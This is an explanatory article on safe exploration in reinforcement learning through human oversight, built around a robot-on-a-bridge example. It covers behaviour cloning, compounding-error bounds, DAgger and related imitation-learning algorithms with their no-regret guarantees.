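# Human intervention in reinforcement learning for safe exploration: DAgger and its extensions

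## Experts, trial and error, and harm during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving scores for the results. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and if it controls a car or a robot arm, they can injure people or break things. One remedy is to have an expert present during training who tells the agent what it should have done, stops it, or takes the controls. Much of the theory behind this remedy comes from imitation learning, a neighbouring field in which an agent copies an expert, and in particular from an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The agent in training is called the learner here, though some papers use "novice", "student" or "robot".

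### A robot on a bridge

Suppose a small delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge without railings, making one decision at each of 100 steps. Its state at each step is how far along the bridge it is, how far it is from the centre line, and which way it points. It then takes an action, such as steering left, steering right or going straight. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps in one run, so T = 100 here.

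Strictly, the state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. Real robots often have only partial information, such as the view from one camera. The usual algorithms still run on partial information, though they may perform worse (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

Reinforcement learning papers mostly score a run by its return, the sum of its rewards, where higher is better. They often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% as much. The theory of DAgger uses costs instead, without discounting. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, assigns each action in each state a cost between 0 and 1 and adds up the costs over the run. Suppose a step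 on course has a cost of 0, a step in the river has a cost of 1, and nobody pulls the robot out before the run ends. If it falls in at step 61 of 100, the total cost is 40. Wind and wet planks make every crossing a little different, so the total cost of a policy π, written J(π), is an average over possible runs. It equals the number of steps, T, times the average cost per step in the states π leads to.

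Those states depend on the policy. A steady policy keeps the robot near the centre line, where it rarely meets the edge, while a policy that pulls slightly to the left brings it to the left edge again and again. Each of the robot's actions affects its next state, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. Most of the difficulties with learning from experts arise from this effect of actions on later states.

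### Copying and trying

The simplest way to use an expert is to record one. Somebody steers the robot over the bridge a few dozen times by remote control, and the recording pairs each state with the action the expert took in it. A standard supervised learning method then fits a policy to these pairs, which is called behaviour cloning. Santana gives the usual measures of misfit. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the measure is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. For a choice among a few actions, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice, which is about 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 0.01 if it is 99%. Training reduces the average misfit without needing a reward or moving the robot.

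Collecting the data is as safe as the expert's driving. The danger begins when the cloned policy drives alone, because one small mistake can take the robot into states that the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes (compounding error). Behaviour cloning also copies the expert's habits unchanged, so if the person at the remote control hesitated halfway across, the robot will learn to hesitate too.

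In reinforcement learning, the robot acts on its own policy from the start and changes it according to the rewards it collects, so it can learn to outperform the expert. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, in most cases with a person correcting the arm during training. They compared the results with behaviour cloning on the same amount of human data. The cloned policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, while the reinforcement learning policies succeeded 100% of the time and took 5.4 seconds. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. Relying on imitation alone for safety can therefore mean giving up a large improvement in performance.

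The drawback is that the robot has to try things. Model-free methods, which matter most here, adjust the policy directly from the states visited and the rewards received, without predicting what an action will do. Santana illustrates trial and error with an agent drawn as a rabbit on a four-cell grid. The rabbit moves east and gets nothing, moves north and finds a carrot worth 10, then moves west and lands on a hazard worth minus 100, which it could not have predicted from its earlier moves.

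Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free learner avoids a harmful action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a bad score. A similar action can be enough because a neural network applies what it has learned in one state to states that resemble it. Falling off the left edge at step 20 may well teach a robot to avoid that edge at step 70, but it may or may not teach it to avoid the right edge. Either way, the robot has to fall at least once to learn.

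Model-based methods build a model of how the world responds and can try out actions inside it. Saunders and colleagues thought that such a learner might identify disastrous actions without ever taking them, much as chemists know to avoid certain substances that nobody has ever been exposed to. But the model would have to be accurate about the edge of the bridge, and a robot that has kept to the middle has little data from there.

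### Harm during training and harm afterwards

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, define safe exploration as collecting informative experience while avoiding catastrophic failures. Their formal version totals reward and harm separately and requires the final policy to keep its expected harm below a set limit. However, the agent goes through a series of policies during training, starting with a random one, and each causes harm. The harm done in training is the total across all these policies, and a limit on the final policy does not limit that total.

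A robot can be safe after training without having been safe during it. If it falls into the river on 300 of its first 1,000 crossings and then never again, the finished policy passes any test, but the workshop has had to repair the robot 300 times. A robot can also be safe during training and unsafe afterward, which matters more when a human guards the learner. If somebody catches the robot every time it nears the edge, it may finish training without a fall and then go over on its first day alone.

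Mani and colleagues also aim to avoid policies that do little damage on average but occasionally do a great deal. A plain sum of costs does a poor job of distinguishing rare, severe damage from frequent, minor damage. If the robot crosses the bridge slowly, at a cost of 0.4 for each of the 100 steps, its total cost is 40, the same as when it fell into the river at step 61, though its owner would consider the fall worse. A heavier penalty for the river would rank the fall as worse, but the learner receives that penalty only after falling in.

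Saunders and colleagues therefore separate actions that are merely poor from catastrophic ones, which the person watching finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go slowly, for example, but it may never hit a pedestrian. They give no formula for catastrophe and let the human decide what counts. Because the permitted number of catastrophes is zero, a method that only makes them rarer does not meet the standard.

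An expert is one of several ways to make exploration safer, but the alternatives have their own requirements. Training in simulation requires a simulator close enough to reality for what is learned to transfer, which Saunders and colleagues considered infeasible for many tasks that involve people. Hand-written constraints require an engineer to identify dangerous states in advance and design a way for the robot to recover near them. *SafeExplorer* (2026) relies on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller, and with a controller that had a 97% catch rate, there were still about 9,600 falls in simulated training. Starting from a known safe policy requires having one, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges that such a policy may be far from the best.

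Saunders and colleagues wrote in 2017 that human oversight was the only way to avoid all accidents in complex real-world domains. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that safe exploration requires human oversight, together with physical safeguards. Luo and colleagues used both a person at the controls and a low-level controller that limited what the arm could do, so that the learner could try random movements. However, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) write in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that complex applications would require a prohibitive amount of human labour.

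### Labelling, blocking and taking over

The expert supplies the actions that the learner copies or is corrected by. The expert can be a person or a program. When Ross and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros., their expert was a planner, another program that chose near-optimal moves. The overseer watches the learner and can stop it. On the bridge, one person with a remote control would probably do both jobs, but the two jobs require different skills.

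An expert can label each state the robot drives through with the action it should have taken. In the procedure that Santana describes, the expert labels the record after the run, when the robot may already have fallen into the river. The label "steer right" for the moment before the fall will improve the next policy, but it comes too late to prevent the fall. Labelling is also hard for the expert, who has to name the right action in positions that no competent driver would get into.

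The overseer can also block an action. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a human sees the current state and the learner's proposed action before it is carried out. If the action is catastrophic, the human substitutes a safe one; otherwise the learner's action goes through. The human has to recognise danger in time and know one harmless substitute, which is much less demanding than knowing how to drive well. If someone has already specified what is safe, software can do similar work. Gu and colleagues list three versions: removing unsafe actions from the learner's choices, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, and shifting an unsafe action to a nearby safe one.

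Taking over lasts longer. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the operator could take control of the arm at any step with a three-dimensional mouse, steer it for a while and hand control back. They found this crucial when the policy was heading for a state it could not recover from, or had got stuck and would have wasted a long time. A takeover therefore doesn't prove that danger was imminent. On the bridge, the overseer may take over because the robot is half a wheel over the edge, or because it has been turning in circles for 30 steps and delaying the parcel.

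A query is a request for the expert's action in a state, whether or not anybody carries that action out. An intervention is any act by which the overseer changes what the robot actually does, either by blocking a single action or by taking over. Labelling a recorded run involves 100 queries and no intervention. An overseer who grabs the controls unasked intervenes without a query. When a robot stops at the edge and asks a person to drive, there is both a query and an intervention. Only an intervention can prevent harm in the current run; a query whose answer is not carried out can at most prevent harm in later runs. These terms are used more loosely in the literature. For example, Luo and colleagues write that their system "queries" a human operator for corrections, although in their procedure the human decides when to step in.

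### What reinforcement learning took from DAgger

DAgger has the expert label the states that the learner itself reaches, then retrains the learner on all the labels so far. This is imitation learning, and it uses no reward. Ross and colleagues allow for the case in which nobody knows or observes the true cost of an action, so their learner minimises its disagreement with the expert. The algorithm was designed to train the learner on the states it would really meet, not for safety. The two control tasks in the original paper were video games, where a crash does no harm.

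DAgger shares a hazard with reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning keeps the expert in control until the data are collected, whereas DAgger lets a partly trained policy act to find out which states it reaches. On a real bridge, that means falls, whether or not training uses a reward. Later versions addressed this by letting a human take over. *BEE* (2026), a paper on training robots with human help, describes a shift from a human who is always available to answer queries to takeovers that depend either on the human's judgement, as in HG-DAgger, or on a risk budget, as in ThriftyDAgger.

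Reinforcement learning researchers then adopted this way of collecting data but kept their own way of learning from it. Luo and colleagues say that their procedure resembles HG-DAgger in that a human takes over when the policy does badly, but that they use the resulting data to optimise the policy for reward, whereas HG-DAgger would fit it to the human's actions. *OHP-RL* (2026) explains that the change was meant to let the agent improve beyond what the human showed it while keeping exploration safe. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which uses a second learning agent to decide when to take over, credits interactive imitation learning (DAgger and its relatives) with establishing the principle of collecting data by targeted intervention.

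## Why small imitation errors compound

A cloned policy can agree with the expert in 999 states out of 1,000 and still drive badly, because those 1,000 states come from the expert's own runs. On the bridge, the recordings don't show what to do near the edge, so a clone that strays there is likely to make another mistake. The resulting growth in total error is called compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) names it as a common reason for having robots carry out several actions before they look again.

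Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a program meets in use differ from those in its training data. For example, a photo classifier trained on summer pictures may face it when used in winter. A cloned driver causes the shift through its own actions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, point out that many policies also take their own previous action as an input, so each action directly affects the next input. Their example is a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who braked a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the learner comes to predict braking from its previous action. If it brakes by mistake, that action then prompts it to brake again.

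De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine attributed such failures to the learner mistaking correlation for cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner observes every relevant variable in those experiments, so cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data from every situation. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited choice of policies, and propose correcting for the states the learner actually visits.

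### A cost that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between a clone and its expert can grow with the square of the horizon. The version that Ross and colleagues give is short. Let π* be the expert's policy, and let ε be the probability that the learner's policy π picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. If every step costs between 0 and 1, then

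J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Suppose a learner and an expert start at the same end of two identical bridges, with the same gusts of wind, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. As long as the learner picks the expert's actions, both pass through the same states. The chance that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. These rates average ε over T steps, so the chance of any disagreement during the run is at most their sum, Tε. A run without a disagreement incurs the same total penalty as the expert's run, and a run with one incurs at most T more, so the expected extra penalty is at most T × Tε.

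Now take the bridge with T = 100 and ε = 0.001. The expert's cost is 0. Suppose that one slip spoils the step on which it happens and every later step. Step t then escapes only if the robot has made no slip in the first t steps, which has probability (1−ε)^t. The expected number of spoiled steps is

T − [(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + … + (1−ε)^T] ≈ 100 − 95.1 = 4.9.

The bound gives 10. If the robot instead corrects every slip by the next step, each slip affects only one step and the expected cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The error rate on the expert's states is the same in both cases, so a test on held-out recordings would not show the difference. On a bridge twice as long, the expected cost rises to 18.8 if slips spoil the rest of the run and to 0.2 if the robot corrects them.

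The cost of 4.9 is about half the bound because a mistake is equally likely early or late, so on average half the run remains after it. Another policy could reach the bound exactly. Suppose it goes wrong on the first step in 10% of runs and never makes a first mistake later. Its average error over the 100 steps is still 0.001, but its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ross and colleagues cite an imitation problem with the same arithmetic, in which the clone's cost is (1−εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which equals T²ε when the expert's cost is zero. So nobody can derive a smaller general bound from T and ε alone, at least while Tε is below 1.

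In another example, from Kääriäinen, a learner predicts a sequence using the previous output as input. During training that output is always correct, but in use it is the learner's own. When outputs are yes-or-no, an error persists until a second error happens to flip the sequence back. With the numbers from the bridge example, the formula for this case gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, so an occasional lucky correction hardly helps.

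The bound also becomes uninformative quickly. If the learner errs on 1% of the states the expert visits, the bound over 100 steps is 100 errors, the same as failing at every step, so it guarantees nothing about the learner's performance.

### Recovery cost

A slip can spoil the rest of a run by dropping the robot into the river or by putting it on a strip of planks beside its usual path. On the strip, the clone keeps choosing wrongly, although a competent driver would be back on course one step later. If each step on the strip carries a penalty of 1, cloning incurs a penalty of 4.9 in either case.

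The recovery cost, u, separates them by asking what would happen if the expert took over after the wrong action. Write Q(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a in state s at step t and then letting the expert act until the end of the run. Ross and colleagues require that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a, every step t and every state s that the learner can reach at that step. The recovery cost is the smallest u for which this holds. On the strip of planks it is 1. In the river it depends on when the robot falls: a fall at step 61 adds 40 and a fall at step 1 adds 100. Since u has to cover the worst step, it is 100.

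With u in hand there is a second bound, for a policy whose error rate is ε on the states that the learner itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof compares a series of crossings in which the learner drives for progressively more steps before the expert takes over. In crossing 0 the expert drives throughout. In crossing 1 the learner drives the first step and the expert the rest, and so on up to crossing 100, where the learner drives throughout. Crossings t−1 and t differ only in who acts at step t. In both, the learner drives before that step, so its actions determine the states the robots reach, and the expert drives afterward. Crossing t can therefore have a higher cost only if the learner's action at step t differs from the expert's. The increase is then at most u, so on average it is at most u times the learner's error rate at that step. Adding up the 100 differences gives a bound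 of uTε.

The ε in this bound is the error rate on the learner's own states, while the ε in T²ε is the error rate on the expert's states. The clone that strays onto the strip errs in 0.1% of the expert's states, but it takes the wrong action in 4.9 of its own 100 steps, so its error rate on its own states is 4.9%. With u = 1, the new bound is therefore 4.9 again. The improvement comes only if the error rate on the learner's own states falls to 0.1%, which brings the cost to 0.1. DAgger, the subject of the next section, collects its data with that aim.

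Even this does not help in the river example, where u = 100 and the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as T²ε. Whenever u is of order T, low error on the learner's own states gives no better guarantee than low error on the expert's states. This problem comes up again in "Errors that cannot be undone, and asking for help".

Between these extremes, u can stay small however long the run is. Ross and colleagues give the example of an expert who soon brings the system back to where it would have been without the mistake. If the effect of a wrong action shrinks by a tenth at every step, the total damage is about ten steps' worth, whether the bridge is 100 steps long or 10,000. They also note that u is at most 1 if the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, since an expert in control never disagrees with itself. But under that cost, an action that tips the robot into the river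 counts as one mistake, the same as any other.

### Steering angles and exponential growth

Both bounds treat an action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between left, right and straight on, but a learner that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example in which a learner sees n exact samples of a smooth function and can get its average distance from the truth down to about 1/n without matching it exactly anywhere. Then ε = 1 and the T²ε bound is useless. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also compound.

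They therefore measured how far the learner's action is from the expert's on the expert's states, and compared this with the extra cost when the learner is in control. With discrete actions, this kind of gap is at most polynomial in the horizon, and one choice of training loss can remove it in some problems (see "Do corrections beat more demonstrations?"). They proved that the gap can be exponential with continuous actions.

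The conditions look harmless. The next state is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state and action, though the learner does not know the function. The system is also stable, in that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when actions are chosen without regard to the state and when the expert chooses them. The expert's action is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. The imitator's is too, except that it may add random noise with the same distribution in every state. The learner has n recorded runs and no further access to the expert or the system.

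Under these conditions, there are problems where some method achieves a small error on the expert's states, and that error shrinks as n grows. But for every method that produces this kind of imitator, in at least one of these problems the loss when the imitator drives is larger than that error by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling set by how sharply the imitator's actions can change with the state. The value of 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,300 for 200. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards, does not avoid the problem, because the result holds however a method uses the recordings.

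A simplified example shows how a small error can grow. Suppose x is the robot's signed distance from the centre line, and the next x is ξρx plus the steering action. ρ is slightly above 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1, but the recordings don't show which because the expert never leaves the line. Close to the line, any smooth policy steers by roughly kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the drift by either ρ + k or −ρ + k. For any k, at least one of these factors has magnitude ρ or more. With ρ = 1.1, a drift of one millimetre can become about 14 metres in 100 steps.

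In this toy version the drift grows even if the learner does nothing. The actual proof uses systems that are stable when left alone but that the learner's own commands destabilise. Each of two experts stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other's. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random commands did better than the learned policies. The learned policies also got worse at controlling the system during training while their error on held-out data fell, so an engineer watching only the held-out error would have thought they were improving.

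Breaking one of the conditions can limit the compounding. In the toy example, a policy with memory can infer ξ from how the robot responded to its last action. A policy that chooses between steering by ρx and by −ρx with equal probability cancels the drift half the time and more than doubles it the other half. A policy that changes abruptly from one distance to the next can also succeed. A learner that knows how the system responds can consider only policies that keep the system stable. If the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the states, the error of plain cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon. But if the system is unstable without the expert's steering, no policy learned from the expert's ordinary runs is safe in general, because the factor becomes 2^T given enough state variables.

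Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two practical remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Action chunking predicts several actions and carries them out without checking the state in between. In a system that is stable on its own, errors fade during each chunk, and with long enough chunks the error bound no longer depends on the horizon. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability, simple chunking was disastrous. Noise injection disturbs the expert's commands in some runs but records the action the expert intended, so the data show how to recover. It limits error growth to a factor of T even in unstable systems, provided that they are smooth and the expert can stabilise them. However, the expert has to drive a deliberately unsteady robot, which is itself a safety problem on a real bridge.

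It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, cloned human demonstrations of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current view succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2%, and policies that chose every action from a view several steps old 94.0%. They attribute this to older views containing less accumulated error. For a class of smooth systems, they proved that error over T steps can grow as 2^T for a policy that reacts to the current state, but at most as (k+1)^(T/k) with chunks or delays of k steps. For T = 100 and k = 10, that is roughly 10^30 compared with 3 × 10^10.

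These are worst cases, and the second number is not very reassuring either. The growth was found to be only quadratic where commands set the robot's position directly. Compounding also does not explain the whole gap in success rates. People pause, for example, before they pull open a drawer, and a policy that sees only the current view cannot tell how long the pause has lasted.

### Three regimes

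Spencer and colleagues offer a test for whether compounding errors are serious enough to justify paying an expert to watch the robot. The test depends on whether the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's and whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach.

If the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, they call the regime easy. With enough recordings, the error ε goes to zero, and so does T²ε. They found that several standard benchmarks are in this regime. With 25 expert runs, plain cloning scored 500 on CartPole, the same as the expert, 5,349 on Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against 4,487. It did worse on Ant, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, with wide variation. Good scores on such tasks are therefore little evidence that a method can handle compounding error.

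Often the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. For instance, a person at the remote control may feel the wind before the robot's camera shows any drift. Some error then remains however many recordings there are, and the outcome depends mainly on how well the expert covers the states the learner visits. In what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Its error on its own states is then at most Cε, and the relay argument gives an extra cost of at most TCuε. If the clone spends 5% of its steps on the strip of planks and the expert 0.5%, the ratio there is 10. If the ratio is no higher elsewhere, C = 10, and with u = 1 the bound is 1, compared with 10 from T²ε. The new bound is no better than T²ε once C times u reaches T.

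In this middle regime, the learner can interact with a simulator instead of the expert. ALICE, a method from Spencer and colleagues, runs the learner in simulation to find which states it visits, then gives more weight to the recorded states that the learner visits more often than the expert did. If the estimated weights are accurate, the performance gap between the learner and the expert grows in proportion to T, without any new queries to the expert. The learner's falls also happen in simulation, provided a faithful simulator exists.

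In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and also reaches states that the expert never visits. The bridge example falls in this regime if the expert always keeps to the centre line, because reweighting the demonstrations cannot create an example of recovery from the edge. Spencer and colleagues conclude that error then inevitably grows quadratically in the worst case, unless the expert answers queries in the states that the learner reaches. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) narrows that conclusion somewhat by giving a condition, reward-agnostic policy completeness, under which a learner can avoid quadratic compounding even though it cannot represent the expert's policy.

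The test can wrongly classify a problem as easy because it assumes unlimited recordings. In the problems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, the learner can represent the expert perfectly, so the test would classify them as easy. But with any finite number of recordings, a small error remains and can grow exponentially. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* also objects to the assumption of unlimited expert data, because collecting it by remote control is laborious.

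In the hardest settings, querying an expert can reduce the extra cost to uTε, but this is an improvement only if the expert can still recover from the learner's mistakes. Spencer and colleagues describe environments, such as a narrow bridge without railings, where good and bad paths diverge sharply and even the best actions are useless after one wrong turn.

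## DAgger and its no-regret guarantee

A policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches itself has a total cost at most uTε above the expert's. Nobody can collect those states in advance, because they depend on the policy and change when it is retrained. DAgger therefore alternates between running the policy and retraining it.

### The algorithm

On the bridge, the procedure of Ross and colleagues goes as follows:

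1. The expert drives the robot across a few times, and an engineer fits a first policy to the recordings. Up to here this is behaviour cloning.
2. The robot crosses again. At each step, a random draw puts the expert in control with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every state the robot visited with the action that he or she would have taken there, whoever was in control at the time.
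4. The engineer adds the new pairs of states and labels to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The engineer then tests the policies from all rounds and keeps the best.

Suppose the first clone drifts onto the strip of planks beside its usual path and stays there for 40 steps. The expert labels each of those 40 states "steer right", and the next policy learns to come back. It may overcorrect and end up on the other side, where the expert has never been either, and the expert then labels those states in the next round. Each round therefore adds states that the learner reached through its own actions, all labeled by the expert.

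The first round uses β = 1, since there is no learner yet. Ross and colleagues then either shrink β by a constant factor each round, for example 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, or set it to 0 from the second round. The second option has no decay rate to tune, and they found that it often works best. However, early policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies will never visit, so the expert spends time on labels of little use. Keeping β above 0 for longer can reduce this waste.

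But β has to fade, and the formal condition is that its average over all rounds goes to zero. If β stayed at 0.1, the expert would act about once every ten steps, and the chance that the learner drives all 100 steps alone would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The expert might keep pulling the robot back before it got far along the strip of planks. The training data would then come from a robot with occasional help, which it won't have after training.

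Randomly switching control between the expert and the learner suits an expert that is a program but is awkward for a person. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching makes the system oscillate and makes corrections hard to give. Later versions let the human keep control for a continuous stretch (see "Who decides when the expert takes over"). Mixing is still used when the expert is a formula or a program. For example, *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) mixes the expert into the runs to keep learning stable, although it fits each new policy only to states from the latest round.

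### Forward Training, SEARN and SMILe

Three earlier methods also trained the learner on states it had helped to reach. Ross and Bagnell proposed two of them in 2010. One of these, Forward Training, learns a separate policy for every time step. The first policy learns from the starting states, the second from the states the first leads to, and so on, so each policy trains on exactly the states it will meet. But the bridge example needs 100 policies, trained in order, and nobody can use any of them until the last is finished.

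SEARN came from language processing. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) treated tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence as a series of decisions in which earlier answers affect later ones. Training starts from a policy that looks up the correct answers. In each round, the program runs its current policy, tries every possible action at every step, and lets the policy finish the sentence each time to measure the resulting error. It then trains a new classifier on these measurements. The next policy chooses at random between the new classifier and the old policy at every decision.

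Trying every action is quick when the input is a sentence, but a 100-step bridge crossing with three possible actions per step would require 300 additional partial crossings. Each new classifier also has to be blended in slowly. Daumé and colleagues' guarantee uses a weight of 1/T³ for each new classifier and 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 9.2 million rounds for T = 100. They call these settings pessimistic and in practice tune them on held-out data.

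The other method from 2010, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), only needs the expert's labels. It starts with the expert in full control and shifts a little probability to a newly trained policy in each round. Its guarantee requires on the order of T² log T rounds, and the result is again a random mixture. With the setting that Ross and colleagues used in their experiments, the policy from the first round still chooses about 11% of the actions after 20 rounds, and the newest policy only about 1.5%. The first policy is a plain clone of the expert, trained without examples of recovery. DAgger instead returns a single deterministic policy.

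### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that must make each choice before they know its loss. In each round, the algorithm picks a policy and then learns the loss that every policy would have had in that round. The losses can change in any way from round to round, and may even be chosen to make the algorithm do badly.

No program can do well on arbitrary losses, so the benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, the single policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds. Regret is the program's average loss minus that policy's average loss. A method is no-regret if this gap goes to zero as the number of rounds increases. Its losses can still be high, but then every fixed policy would also have done badly.

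Follow-the-Leader is the simplest such method. In every round, it picks whatever would have done best over the previous rounds. Suppose a program names a number between 0 and 1 each round, and its loss is the squared distance to a target that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. Follow-the-Leader names the average of past targets, which soon settles near 0.5. If it starts at 0.5, its average loss over 100 rounds is about 0.268, compared with 0.25 for always naming 0.5, so its average regret is about 0.018.

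Now allow only the answers 0 and 1, and count mistakes. The leader changes after every round or two, and if ties go to the latest target, the program is wrong in every round after the first. Always answering 0 would have been wrong half the time. The squared distance avoids this because it is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. One more target among n then moves the best answer by only about 1/n. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, sketch the proof. If α is the least curvature and G the steepest slope, round n adds at most G²/(2αn) to the total regret, so the average regret after N rounds is at most

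(G²/2α) × (ln N + 1)/N.

For the number game this gives 0.056 after 100 rounds, safely above the actual 0.018.

DAgger fits this scheme if we define the loss ℓᵢ(π) as the average disagreement between policy π and the expert on the states visited in round i. The robot reached those states under the policy of round i, but π can be any policy, including one that has never controlled the robot. Fitting a policy to all the data after round i means finding the π that minimizes ℓ₁(π) + ℓ₂(π) + … + ℓᵢ(π), which is Follow-the-Leader. If the learner's policy controls the robot in round i with no expert mixed in, its loss ℓᵢ is its error on the states it visits itself.

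### The proof

Let N be the number of rounds, ε_N the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight on all the collected states, and γ_N the average regret against that policy. By definition, the learner's policies have an average loss of ε_N + γ_N on the states collected in their own rounds.

Because the expert sometimes acts, those are not quite the states that each policy would reach alone. Ross and colleagues bound the difference with a lemma. The learner chooses all T actions in a run with probability (1 − β)^T, and such runs have the same distribution as runs without an expert. The expert acts at least once in the remaining runs, which make up at most a fraction Tβ of the total. The absolute differences in probability over all states therefore sum to at most 2Tβ, and never to more than 2. If M is the largest possible loss in one state, the policy's loss on its own states exceeds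 its measured loss by at most 2M min(1, Tβ).

The last step is that the best of N numbers is no larger than their average. So some policy in the sequence has a loss on its own states of at most

ε_N + γ_N + (2M/N) × [min(1, Tβ₁) + … + min(1, Tβ_N)].

The mixing term goes to zero if β fades fast enough. With T = 100 and M = 1, if β halves each round, the sum in brackets levels off at about 8.6. The whole term is then 0.86 after 20 rounds, which is too large to be useful, and 0.017 after 1,000. Setting β to 0 after the first round reduces the term to 0.002 after 1,000 rounds. If β stays at 0.1, every entry in the sum is 1 and the term never falls below 2.

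Ross and colleagues then join this to the result from the last section. If the loss in each state is at least as large as the probability of disagreeing with the expert, the best policy's extra cost is at most uT times the expression above. With a strongly convex loss and a number of rounds of order uT, ignoring logarithms, the regret and mixing terms contribute only a constant, and

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

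The number of rounds is on the order of 100 for the strip of planks, where u = 1, and 10,000 for the river, where u = 100.

These figures assume that the robot drives often enough in each round for the engineer to know the average loss exactly. With m crossings per round, the bound has an extra term of M√(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. This version of the bound replaces ε_N with the loss on the recorded states, which an engineer can measure. Reducing the extra term to 0.01 per step with M = 1 and 95% confidence takes about 60,000 crossings. Ross and colleagues expected a finer analysis to cut the required number from order T² to roughly order T. Either way, the guarantee is a poor guide to how much training a particular robot needs, and their own experiments used 20 rounds.

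### Conditions for the guarantee

The bound is only useful if ε_N is small, which requires one policy that agrees with the expert on nearly all the states from every round. If the learner's set of policies includes the expert's, ε_N can be zero. Otherwise it depends partly on how badly the early rounds went. A robot that spent its first rounds in unusual positions on the bridge has to fit the labels from there too, and a simple policy may lose some accuracy on the centre line as a result. DAgger still has an advantage over cloning in this case. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) compares the two approaches when no available policy matches the expert, and finds that the remaining misfit is multiplied by T² in the cost for cloning and by uT for the interactive methods it analyses. However, the misfit is on different states in the two cases, so a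 smaller factor does not always mean a smaller cost.

Strong convexity is harder to satisfy. The number of wrong actions isn't convex, because it jumps by one when a policy's action at a state switches from right to wrong. Engineers usually replace it with a smooth convex loss that is never smaller, but Li and Zhang note that if no policy fits perfectly, the policy that minimises this loss can differ greatly from the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Keeping the mistake count does not work in general either. For every horizon of at least three steps, Li and Zhang constructed a problem in which the average regret does not go to zero for any learner that picks one of its available policies per round, even at random. Each policy does badly on the states it leads to, although one fixed policy would have done better on the same collected states.

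Their remedy is to choose randomly among the policies at every step of a run. This makes the loss linear in the probabilities of choosing each policy, so standard no-regret methods apply. It also brings back the random mixtures that Ross and colleagues wanted to avoid. Many people train neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. Cheng and Boots report that the approach has still worked well for these networks.

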